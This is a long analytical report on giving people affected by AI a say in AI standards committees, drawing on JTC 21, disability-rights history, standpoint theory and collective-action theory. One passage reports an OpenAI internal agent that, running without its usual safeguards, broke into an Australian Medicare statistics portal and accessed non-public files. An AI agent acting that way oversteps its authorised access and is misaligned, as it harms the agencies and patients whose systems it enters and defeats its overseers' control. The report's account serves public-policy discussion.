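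JTC 21 would still need to find those people. It could ask benefits offices to invite a random sample of claimants, who wouldn't need to belong to an organisation. But if JTC 21 skipped this step, individual claimants would be unlikely to notice. Corporate Europe Observatory, an established organisation with staff, brought the complaint about JTC 21's secrecy, and the European Ombudsman took more than 16 months to decide it. Few individuals would pursue a complaint for that long.

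Reserving seats for affected people stops a committee from claiming to be balanced because it includes outsiders of any kind. If JTC 21 had applied Canada's 30 percent minimum to the 143 members it had in early 2025, affected people would have held 43 seats. All of civil society held about 13 at the time.

It is much harder to say who could fill the reserved seats. Canadian law defines disability, whereas almost everyone is affected by AI in some way. An engineer from a software company has probably applied for a job through an automated system and could claim to qualify. The seats would have to go to people with recent experience of a particular use, such as benefits claimants for a standard on benefits software. Because countries hold the votes, national mirror committees would also have to reserve seats. Otherwise, the new members could speak at European meetings but still be outvoted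 when their national committees decide how to vote.

A majority makes sense on a board that deals only with accessibility. General AI standards, such as the one on risk management, apply to hiring, schools, medicine and border control, and no single group has a good claim to control them. If several groups shared a majority, they might want different things, as blind pedestrians and wheelchair users did over kerbs. A majority could work for a narrow standard, such as one on software that assesses disability benefits.

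The EU has begun to balance interests on the Advisory Forum, which advises it about the AI Act. On 16 November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair to represent its commercial views and another to represent its non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. This resembles the alternating chair of the U.S. Access Board. But the forum does not write standards, and its non-commercial co-chair comes from a digital rights organisation, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, not from a group of people harmed by AI.

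When a group chooses its own representatives, officials cannot pick the people they find easiest to deal with. Disabled people's organisations chose their own representatives for the UN drafting group, but the US president chooses the public members of the Access Board. The method transfers unchanged to AI where the affected group has an organisation. A trade union can nominate someone to work on a standard for workplace surveillance, and that person has to answer to the union's members. People turned down by a bank's software have no such organisation, so someone else would have to choose for them. The Inclusive Design Research Centre suggests letting the public help nominate committee members. That would expose an obviously unsuitable choice, but it would not make the representative answerable to anyone.

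### Speed and confidentiality

Reserved seats and paid members evidently did not make Canada's accessibility standards unusually slow to write. Critics may still object that these methods would further delay AI standards, which are already late. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Technical Committees Explained* (2022) gives an average of 24 to 30 months to complete a standard. JTC 21 adopted its first standard written for the AI Act 38 months after the Commission's request. The comparison does not show that inclusion saves time, because the Canadian committees had to satisfy only one country.

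Some methods take time. Committees have to send documents out earlier if members need them in accessible formats, and plain-language summaries need a writer. Committees can do most of this while drafting. The centre held its three sessions within two months, about 5 percent of the time JTC 21 took. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the act will not take full effect until 2028, so there is time for such sessions before the first revisions. If a new danger needs an urgent response, a committee could publish an interim standard with an expiry date and consult people before renewing it.

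Confidentiality is a more awkward problem. Companies may speak less freely in front of outsiders, and some documents describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. A claimant with a seat on JTC 21 would have to follow the same rules as everyone else, so giving them a seat would not make secrets public. But those rules would make it hard for the claimant to represent others, because they could not show other claimants a draft and ask what they thought.

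JTC 21 could solve much of this by publishing the question under discussion instead of the document. For example, it could ask whether an error limit should apply to each group separately without revealing trade secrets. It could also open most meetings to guests and close them only for sensitive items. The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends letting outsiders attend, and describes an arrangement with no limit on numbers and no fixed time commitment. The European Ombudsman's call for more openness gives this approach some official support.

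### Token seats

Adding people with lived experience to a committee can make it look fair without changing the standards it writes. The Inclusive Design Research Centre found that committees often treat these people as tokens rather than technical experts, and that members who raise problems get a reputation for being "difficult". One claimant among 143 members would probably be treated the same way.

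Giving affected people more than one seat would help, partly because they disagree with each other, as the two American organisations of blind people did about detectable warnings. With a rule change, JTC 21 could also accept minority reports, as the Access Board's advisory committees do. If the Commission had to answer a minority report before citing a standard, a member who lost the vote could still affect the outcome.

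The Access Board's quorum rule is stronger, because the Board cannot hold a valid meeting unless enough public members attend. An AI committee could apply a similar rule to votes on limits for errors that harm people. The rule would work only if the committee paid its public members and filled vacancies quickly. Otherwise illness or an empty seat could stop the work, and other members would blame the people the rule was meant to help.

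### Companies that go elsewhere

Companies could avoid a demanding committee by taking their work to a more lenient one. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, mention "regulatory venue shopping" by international firms as a reason to make countries' AI rules more consistent. They also cite a database of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, so a company that dislikes one has many others to choose from.

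This risk is greater when a company would lose little by leaving. A supplier that ignores a harmonised standard gives up the presumption of conformity, so it has good reason to stay, even on a committee with 43 claimants, patients and job applicants. The Canadian AI standard offers no such benefit, and an employer that finds it too strict can ignore it. Governments that want affected people on a committee therefore need to reward companies for following its standards, for example with access to public contracts.

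Companies can also avoid affected people without leaving JTC 21, because it adopts many texts from ISO and IEC. If companies settle the difficult questions in those bodies first, seats reserved for affected people in JTC 21 will come too late to influence the answers. Before adopting an international text, JTC 21 could prevent this by reopening any clause that decides who bears the harm from a system's errors. European bodies do not have to accept international standards unchanged, since the Commission has refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

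## Does being affected give people knowledge that AI safety experts lack?

A standards committee might have two reasons for giving a benefit claimant a seat. The claimant may know about harms the other members have missed. The claimant may also have a right to a say because the standard will affect their life, even if they tell the committee nothing new. Disabled people drew both arguments from the social model of disability.

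A committee that only wants claimants' knowledge can interview them or study their complaints without giving them a vote. Accepting the argument from legitimacy requires a committee to share some of its power with them, whether or not the standard improves.

### The argument from knowledge

Standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, gives the fullest version of the first argument. Marxists had argued that workers could understand a capitalist economy better than its owners did. Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and others extended the idea to women and other groups with little power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*.

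Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, uses the term "inversion thesis" for the central claim that people whom others dismiss as uninformed may know some things better than the people in charge. For example, a claimant has to learn how a benefits office really treats people to live on its payments, while a manager there can have a good career without learning this and may prefer not to know.

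Wylie argues that being oppressed does not automatically give people more knowledge. A person's social location, such as being poor or disabled, shapes what they experience. People achieve a standpoint by working out how power has shaped what they and others know. A claimant whom the face-matching software wrongly refuses knows how the refusal affected them, but they would have to compare their case with many others to find out that the software refuses 30 percent of people with burns or facial paralysis. UPIAS had made a similar point about disabled people.

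The theory also doesn't require anyone to accept whatever affected people believe. The philosopher Milanovich says its purpose is to interpret those beliefs critically, because the dominant ideology distorts them too. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that outsiders can achieve a group's standpoint, so a man can achieve a feminist one. By the same reasoning, an engineer who had listened to claimants for years could bring much of their knowledge to a committee. Under the argument from knowledge, a committee must therefore learn from affected people but need not give them seats.

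### The argument from legitimacy

The second argument usually rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl applied it to governments, but some later writers extend it to companies and other private organisations, which would include standards bodies. A rival principle gives a say only to people an authority commands. That would give claimants little say, because a standard for face-matching software places duties on its supplier, not on them.

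The all-affected principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the committee decides, which depends on who takes part. A committee considering only an overall limit on errors may see no reason to invite people with facial paralysis, who would gain most from a separate limit for each group.

In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) avoids this circle by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Goodin accepts that this means including nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question, but thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake will vote at random and make no difference to the result.

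This is true on average but not in a single vote. Suppose 100 affected people favour a rule by 60 to 40, and another 10,000 people vote by tossing coins. The coin-tossers will usually split by more than 20 votes one way or the other, which can overturn the affected people's 20-vote majority, so the rule would pass only about 58 percent of the time. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding whom to include.

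Other philosophers have tried to limit the principle. Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases inclusion on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote, since a law can instead require decision-makers to review the effects on people's interests.

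Standards bodies could combine these ideas by giving seats to people whose income, health or liberty depends on a system, and by adding a duty to consider everyone else. Dahl worried that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision, but standards bodies already form different committees for different subjects. They would still have to decide whose stake was large enough for a seat, and companies would lobby over that too.

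### Unfair decisions about individuals

Experts have compiled many lists of AI harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) warns that these lists tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases, and that the public usually has no part in classifying harms.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built a list of AI harms from the public's complaints. The team, based mainly at Google, used an AI model to pick out about 575,000 relevant posts from 5.7 million on Reddit. The model then sorted the harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without using any existing list. The researchers compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a well-known expert classification. Their list fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 types of risk, partly covered eight and missed three.

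The posts also described harms missing from the expert list, including some that algorithms cause gig workers. Delivery drivers and paid data labellers described the software that set their pay as unpredictable and manipulative. Elsewhere, job applicants complained of one-way interviews with AI software that did not explain its criteria or make proper accommodations for disabled people. A committee could turn these complaints into requirements, such as showing workers how the software calculated their pay and offering applicants another kind of interview.

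Complaints like these can't show whether the software was biased. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government, describes an experiment that tested ChatGPT for bias. Researchers gave it two versions of a CV, one of which included an award, a scholarship and a presentation that mentioned disability. ChatGPT usually preferred the version without them. Disabled applicants may well have suspected this kind of bias, but demonstrating it took a controlled comparison.

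The argument from legitimacy is also clearest here. A decision about a job or a benefit has an important effect on an identifiable person, so Goodin's problem hardly arises.

### Distress caused by chatbots

About 8,500 of the Reddit posts expressed grief after a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that the writer had treated as a companion. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Some people wrote as if someone had died, though an engineer could easily have seen the change as an upgrade. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this grief in any expert classification they reviewed.

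These accounts suggest practical requirements: advance notice, a gradual withdrawal and a way to save old conversations. They do not settle whether a company should keep the chatbot running, as some of the grieving users wanted. Other posts described addiction to chatbots, which a relative or a doctor might recognise sooner than the user does.

Experts can misjudge these cases too. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. One respondent wrote that AI had cured their psychological problems and that they sometimes used chatbots as companions. The researchers took this as a sign of risky use, but they could not tell from a survey answer whether the chatbot had helped.

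The same survey shows which problems users tend to overlook. Participants read about a fictional chatbot, and about half had to suggest what might go wrong. They most often mentioned poor answers (28 percent of responses) and invented facts (27 percent), and rarely mentioned how developers collect data. Of all the participants, 93 percent used such tools, and the few who did not were more likely to mention data collection. Users' experience would therefore be more useful to a committee writing rules on a chatbot's behaviour than to one writing rules on its training data.

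Reddit is an imperfect source as well. The researchers checked 50 posts that the AI model had classed as describing AI harm and found that 15 did not describe any. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and a person in a severe crisis may not post. A company could also study every post and still give the people who wrote them no say, which would satisfy the argument from knowledge but not the argument from legitimacy.

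### People who never used the system

Many people harmed by AI were not using it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. It found that 39 percent of incidents harmed members of the public who were doing something they could not reasonably avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Users were harmed in 35 percent, and some incidents harmed both groups.

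Sometimes these people know in advance what developers have missed. The submission to the US government gives the example of a wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards with her feet. A self-driving car might fail to recognise her, with fatal results. She can tell a committee that it should test for people who move as she does, even if she has never used such a car or been hit by one.

Patients could contribute much less in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent was running without the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal. It accessed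 both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

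OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. If so, patients had nothing to notice that could have helped anyone detect the breach. But Services Australia knew that it checked the public inbox only once a day, while its security centre worked around the clock. A standard could use that knowledge by requiring companies to contact such a centre directly.

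Patients' claim to a say in the rules therefore rests almost entirely on legitimacy. One such rule sets how long a company may wait before reporting a breach. At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. A three-day deadline would have removed most of that delay, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the breach, which may have been as long as 54 days. A short deadline also leads to more false alarms and less complete reports. Security specialists can estimate the size of these drawbacks, but patients may reasonably value early notice more than the company does.

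The patients were also on the other side of the world from the company. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people now strongly affect others far away, so living near the decision-makers is a poor test of who should have a say. Australia has a vote on international standards but none on an American company's own safety framework.

### Disasters that nobody has lived through

Nobody has lived through a pandemic that an AI system helped to start, or a permanent loss of human control over AI, but experts can test models for dangerous abilities.

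The Reddit complaints are a poor guide to these risks. Rowe and colleagues' classification missed three risks in the MIT repository, including concentration of power, and it covered cyberattacks but not weapons development. A few posts mentioned such subjects, but more than 70 percent concerned harm to the writer. A committee that chose its subjects from lived experience alone would neglect some of the worst risks.

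Survivors of other disasters could still help with emergency plans. A disabled person whom rescuers left behind in a flood may know what the evacuation plan omitted. That knowledge would improve the response to a disaster, but it would not help anyone judge whether a model was safe to release.

Such a disaster could hurt almost anyone, so the argument from legitimacy supports giving the whole public a say, perhaps through a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen people.

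Future generations also have a stake but can't vote. Goodin considers appointing guardians for them, as courts do for children who inherit property. Guardians need to know what the people they represent would want, and to care enough to act on it. Parents can do this fairly well for their children, but nobody is that close to people who will be born in 200 years.

### Tests that are technical or secret

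There is good reason to leave some AI safety tests to specialists. Someone who tests whether a model would help to make a dangerous virus has to know which steps are difficult, and publishing the questions could help an attacker. But neither point justifies letting specialists decide alone what should follow from the results.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that setting an acceptable level of risk for the most advanced models means deciding which dangers to count, how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and what to do about uncertainty. The paper treats the last three as questions of value and calls for a discussion of how much risk society will accept.

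Suppose specialists estimate that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people, or an average of ten deaths a year. Suppose the model would also save ten lives a year by improving medical care. Many people would still refuse the exchange, because the deaths would come all at once or because the people at risk would not be the patients who benefited. If a second team put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the average would rise to 100 deaths a year. Specialists could argue about which estimate was better, but their expertise would not settle how cautious to be while they disagreed.

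Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, criticise the tendency to treat ethical problems in AI as technical ones. They would first ask who is harmed and which of those people's rights are at stake, and they see human rights as a basis for wider participation. On this approach, equal totals would not be enough to justify the release, because the people at risk have claims of their own.

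The public could set a limit on risk without seeing the secret tests, but it would depend on specialists' estimates of that risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concedes that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a threshold may encourage artificially low estimates. Independent specialists would therefore need to check the estimates confidentially and publish how uncertain those estimates are. Otherwise a company could meet the public's limit by lowering its estimate without changing the model.

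## Why are most people affected by AI harder to organise than disabled people?

Benefit claimants may deserve a seat on an AI standards committee, but somebody has to choose who fills it. Disabled people had organisations that could choose their representatives. Most people affected by AI are a dispersed group. They share an interest but have no common identity, contact or organisation through which to pursue it.

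### A million people who lose $20 each

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in a 1965 book why large groups often fail to act. A benefit won for a whole group goes to every member, including those who did nothing to win it (summarised in Olson, 2008).

Suppose a million people each lose $20 because a shopping site's software charges them slightly too much. Together they have $20 million at stake. For $200,000 they could hire a representative with an even chance of persuading a standards committee to forbid the practice. On average this would save the group $10 million, or 50 times the cost.

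But anyone who paid the whole $200,000 would save only $10 on average. Sharing the cost equally would reduce it to 20 cents each, but people would still have no selfish reason to pay. If every dollar raised the chance of success by the same tiny amount, a dollar would be worth $50 to the group but only a two-hundredth of a cent to the person who gave it, and people who gave nothing would get the same refund if the campaign succeeded. The company stands to lose the full $20 million, so it could sensibly spend up to $10 million to be sure of defeating the proposal.

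The problem is much older than Olson's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of neighbours draining a meadow they share. Two neighbours can easily agree to do it, but a thousand could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

Small groups can organise because each member's contribution makes a visible difference. One such group was the five manufacturers that dominated Europe's lift market and most of the drafting of the standard on lift buttons. Large groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise those who don't. Some trade unions made membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates farmers received from linked cooperatives and insurers. Doctors' associations offered members journals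 and referrals.

Unemployed people have no job that could carry such a condition, and no workplace where they would meet. Olson wrote that they were "nowhere organized for collective action". He concluded that collective action tends to favour people who already have money and status. The membership of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, fits that pattern fairly well.

People cooperate more than Olson's argument predicts. Many contribute to large groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some may care about more than their own gain. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody willing to do most of the work for everyone else, though that person has to know the group exists.

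### Groups without a name

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) uses the term "algorithmic groups" for the categories into which AI systems sort people when making decisions. Some of these categories are familiar, such as dog owners, video gamers or single parents. Others are based on mouse movements or the pixels in a picture, and no language has a word for the people in them. People are unlikely to take pride in belonging to a category like this, as someone can in being deaf.

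People in an algorithmic group may never learn that they belong to it. A rejected job applicant, for example, gets an email that mentions neither the software nor the reason. In the interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), Wachter says that anti-discrimination law "can only help those who know that they have been wronged". Even those who know may get no help, because the law in Europe and North America protects an algorithmic group only if someone can link it to a recognised characteristic such as sex or ethnicity.

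Membership of an algorithmic group can also be brief. Wachter gives the example of an applicant who loses one job because of their web browser and the next because of their shopping habits. People keep their gender or disability as they move from school to work, but an algorithmic group may exist for only a short time, and the harm may be a single, slightly higher price.

Each of these obstacles shrinks the group left by the one before. Suppose an employer's software rejects 1,000 applicants because they scroll slowly. If half of them find out that the employer used software, a tenth of those learn the reason, and a tenth of those find one another, only five people are left to start an organisation, and some of them will have found other jobs by then.

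Not everyone harmed by AI is in this position. The slow applicants in the earlier hiring example had disabilities, and disability organisations could take up their case. Wachter's argument applies to people treated on grounds that do not match any recognised characteristic, and it does not measure how many there are.

Governments can also protect people who have never organised. For instance, US law bars employers and health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information, although people who carry a risky gene have not traditionally faced stigma as a group. But a law like this does not give them a representative when someone writes the detailed rules.

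People who use chatbots at least know that they do, but there are more than a billion of them, living under many different legal systems. A user in Brazil and a user in Poland may have the same complaint about the same chatbot, but no common court or regulator and possibly no common language. Disabled people's organisations could usually begin with one city or one national government.

### How disabled people became a political group

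Disabled Americans once looked almost as unlikely to organise as people affected by AI do now. *Politics and Policy in the History of the Disability Rights Movement* (Scotch, 1989) describes them as socially dispersed, without a common identity or much money. Most of those outside institutions lived and worked among people without disabilities. They met other disabled people mainly in medical and rehabilitation centres, where professionals were in charge. People with different disabilities, such as deaf people and wheelchair users, also had different needs.

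Organisations for particular impairments came before a movement that brought people with different impairments together. *Laying the Foundation*, a history of American disability policy, dates the National Association of the Deaf to 1880 and the National Federation of the Blind to 1940. The broader movement began only in the 1960s.

Scotch thinks the disability movement arose partly by accident. Schools and rehabilitation agencies had often put people with all kinds of disabilities in the same room. This was a poor way to teach them, but it helped them see what they had in common. The civil rights, women's and anti-war movements then gave them examples of how to protest.

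Judith Heumann, who later helped to lead the San Francisco sit-in, had made many disabled friends at summer programmes for disabled children. In 1970 she sued the officials who had refused her a teaching certificate because she used a wheelchair, and she started Disabled in Action with the help of these friends. The group grew from about 80 people to 1,500 members in several cities by the spring of 1972.

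Public money helped disabled people organise. The University of California at Berkeley had no accessible housing, so several severely disabled students lived together in its health facility. In 1970 they used federal funding to start a support programme, and in 1972 some of them helped found the first Center for Independent Living, which received a federal grant within months. Activists from different cities also got to know one another in Washington, at the annual meetings of the presidential committee that had sponsored the first accessibility standard. About 150 of them formed a national coalition, and a sympathetic federal official gave it a grant to organise. The government thus paid organising costs that, by Olson's reasoning, no individual had much reason to pay.

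Laws also helped disabled people organise, even when officials neglected those laws. An essay on the educational website Serendip Studio quotes the view that the government endorsed a goal and then ignored it, so disabled people had to fight for it, "and the struggle created consciousness". The 1977 sit-ins over Section 504 fit this description.

The EU's AI Act might have a similar effect. Once its delayed rules apply in December 2027, organisations will have to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant who receives a notice will at least know whom to ask for an explanation.

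A shared disability identity takes work to maintain, because most disabled people grow up in families without other disabled members. For *Identity, Efficiency and Disability Rights*, Little (2009) spent a year observing an independent living centre in an American Midwestern city. About 30 years after the movement began, the people who came for help knew little or nothing about it. The staff ran three-month courses that taught people to see barriers as injustices and challenge them.

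Martha, as Little calls her, joined the course three years after a stroke, hoping to meet others with "handicaps". After two months of discussions, for 15 to 18 hours a week, she decided to complain about a bus with a broken wheelchair lift. She also accused a shop assistant of refusing her an advertised price because she was "a person in a chair". Little studied only one centre, in a poor city, and does not show how many people changed as Martha did. But the account shows that an organisation can create the identity one might expect it to need at the start.

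Most disabled people did not have to join organisations themselves. Scotch estimated that fewer than 100,000 belonged to disability rights organisations, and that perhaps a few thousand were active. People affected by AI could in principle organise with similarly few members.

They would still find it harder than Martha did to connect separate incidents, because she was in a wheelchair both at the bus stop and in the shop. If one system rejects someone because of their browser and another overcharges them because of their shopping habits, they have little reason to think the incidents are related. Disabled people also had decades to organise, whereas many of the first AI standards will be finished within a few years.

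### What an organisation supplies

Image generators often portray disabled people badly, and better training pictures could help. But people who share their photographs risk having them misused. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or visual impairments. Each organisation had assembled 400 photographs for developers to use. The researchers, some of whom work for Microsoft, interviewed each organisation's project lead, taught them the basics of copyright, and then helped them write a licence by adding permissions and bans to a standard one.

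The organisations' memory of past harms shaped the licences. An organisation in Kenya had seen people turn pictures of disabled people into jokes, so it banned any alteration of its images. An organisation of people with dwarfism, which had long refused to help market treatments intended to change its members' bodies, banned all pharmaceutical use of its images, as well as use in entertainment such as wrestling and circus acts. An individual asked to share a photograph might not have thought of either danger.

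The organisations also had the authority to decide on behalf of their members. In the dwarfism organisation, an elected board votes on major questions, such as whether to join an outside project. Its authority has limits in practice. For example, a volunteer committee that runs the annual conference had moved the registration data to a system the board could not open. But a company or standards committee that wants an answer from people with dwarfism at least knows whom to approach.

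Members also have to trust the people who decide for them. The Kenyan organisation tries to earn this trust by explaining how it will use people's information and showing that they benefit. Trust can break down, as it did when the dwarfism organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter and some members objected publicly. The complaints that followed led it to put some people on probation, and its leaders have been more cautious about public statements since.

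Being organised did not give these groups control over how their pictures were used. The Kenyan project lead asked whether the licence terms were "just suggestions", and nobody could promise that anyone would enforce them. All three groups also based their terms on a licence that lets anyone adapt the images and use them commercially, which conflicts with some of the bans they added. The study involved only one lead from each organisation, so it cannot show whether ordinary members agreed with the terms.

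People refused a loan by a bank's software each start without any record of earlier cases, and none of them can accept or reject a proposal on behalf of the others.

### People harmed by automated systems who did organise

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which claims to check, and one factor was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Some of the first parents to fight back had used the same childminding agency, which the authority had investigated. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that their cases were alike. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament took up the case. The government eventually offered victims at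 least €30,000 each and resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and could receive a demand for repayment.

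Volunteers collected claimants' stories under the name #NotMyDebt, and legal aid lawyers brought test cases. A class action followed, and the government settled it in 2020 for about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. The judge who approved the settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

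Many of these claimants were unemployed, a group Olson thought nobody could organise. They did not have to organise themselves, because an Australian class action covers everyone affected unless they opt out. A law firm could therefore act for people who had never met one another or paid it anything.

Families harmed by chatbots have relied on lawsuits and publicity. Megan Garcia, an American lawyer, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Other families sued Character.AI or OpenAI, and in September 2025 several parents testified before a US Senate committee. That autumn OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

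Users who grieved the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4o model won less. Their complaints persuaded the company to bring it back for paying customers within days, but only for about six months.

Drivers for ride-hailing apps have built more lasting organisations. Two British drivers who later helped to found the App Drivers and Couriers Union took Uber to court, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld drivers' right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about the automated systems that managed them. A 2024 EU directive goes further by requiring human oversight of such systems and giving workers' representatives a right to information and consultation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

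### Who remains dispersed

In these cases, the harm was obvious to most people because they received a demand for money, lost an account or lost a child. They could also identify one company or public body as responsible. Most had far more than $20 at stake, and lawyers, journalists or unions did much of the work. Four successes can't prove which feature matters most, because groups that had the same features but failed to organise attract less attention.

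Organising for compensation is also different from filling a seat on a standards committee, because a standard can take years to write and then needs revision. The Robodebt claimants needed to act together only until they had been repaid, and many would rather forget the affair. The drivers are better placed to take part because many still drive, so they have a continuing reason to belong to a union that can nominate a committee member.

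| Group | Would they know about the harm? | How much is at stake for each person? | What could bring them together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform drivers | Usually | Their income | A union and shared work |
| Benefit claimants | Yes, if payments stop | Often hundreds or thousands of dollars | A benefits office or legal aid lawyers |
| Rejected job applicants | Often not | Possibly a job | Very little |
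| Shoppers charged slightly more | Rarely | A few dollars | Almost nothing |
| Possible victims of an AI disaster | Not in advance | Possibly their lives | Nothing that sets them apart from the public |

Notices and explanations could help some rejected applicants to organise, because a job is worth fighting for once they know why they were turned down. They would do much less for the shoppers. Even if all million shoppers learned about the $20 overcharge, one who gave a dollar to the campaign would get back only a two-hundredth of a cent from it.

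## Who can speak for affected people who have no organisation?

A million shoppers who each lose $20 will probably never form an association, and rejected job applicants may not form one for years. Standards committees will not wait for these groups to organise, but they can hear from them indirectly through an existing organisation, a panel drawn by lot, a large survey or a record of complaints. Governments could also help affected people set up their own organisations.

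| Substitute | Who chooses the people who take part? | Whom do they answer to? | What can they decide? | How could their views reach a standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer body or trade union | Its member organisations | Its members, who may not include the people affected | Its own position | An expert in the working group, or a formal opinion on a draft |
| Citizens' panel | The organiser, by lot among volunteers | Nobody | Its recommendations | An answer to a question the committee asks before drafting |
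| Survey or online deliberation | The organiser or a survey company | Nobody | Usually nothing, because the organiser interprets the answers | Evidence for choosing a limit |
| Complaint record | People who complain choose themselves | Nobody | Nothing | New test cases, or an early review of a clause |
| New, publicly funded organisation | The affected people who join | Its members | Its position and its representatives | A seat that it fills itself |

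### Consumer bodies and trade unions

A consumer association or trade union acts as a proxy representative when it speaks for people who did not choose it. The same body can be an organisation *of* one group and *for* another. ETUC, the trade union confederation, is an organisation of workers, whose unions elect its leaders, but it is at best an organisation for unemployed claimants. ANEC works for consumers, but ordinary shoppers cannot vote its leaders out.

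Proxies can supply knowledge, as ANEC did when it gathered evidence from burns hospitals, but their weakness is legitimacy, which matters most when a committee offers a compromise. Suppose the supplier of the face-matching software agrees to cut the limit on wrongful refusals from 3 percent to 2 percent if a consumer body stops asking for a separate limit for each group. With 10,000 genuine claimants, that means 100 fewer wrongful refusals. But the supplier could meet the new limit by improving the software for typical claimants alone, and still wrongly refuse 60 of the 200 people whose faces the software reads badly. A consumer body might reasonably accept the offer on behalf of most claimants, but those 200 people never authorised it to give up their protection.

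A committee could reduce this problem by asking proxies to say whom they have consulted and to publish their position early enough for affected people to contradict it. It could also let proxies hold their seats only until those people have an organisation that can take over.

Proxies are also scarce. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report written with ANEC, ETUC and others, cites an ISO estimate that consumer interests make up less than 1 percent of the stakeholders recorded in its technical bodies. A European organisation that wants liaison status must apply to each committee separately. ISO's consumer policy committee gives advice but does not write standards. ECOS and its partners are not neutral, since they would benefit from a larger role for proxies, but the estimate they cite comes from ISO.

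### Panels drawn by lot

In a citizens' panel, members of the public hear from experts, discuss a subject for several days and make recommendations. The People's Panel on AI brought together 11 people from across England during the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists its seven recommendations, which included a global governing body with citizens on it and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, whose contents companies would share when something went wrong. The panel had wanted to hear more at the summit about harm from social media and about practical protection against AI as a weapon of mass destruction. Ordinary people can evidently care about both present harms and future disasters. But the panel had no formal power to get its recommendations adopted.

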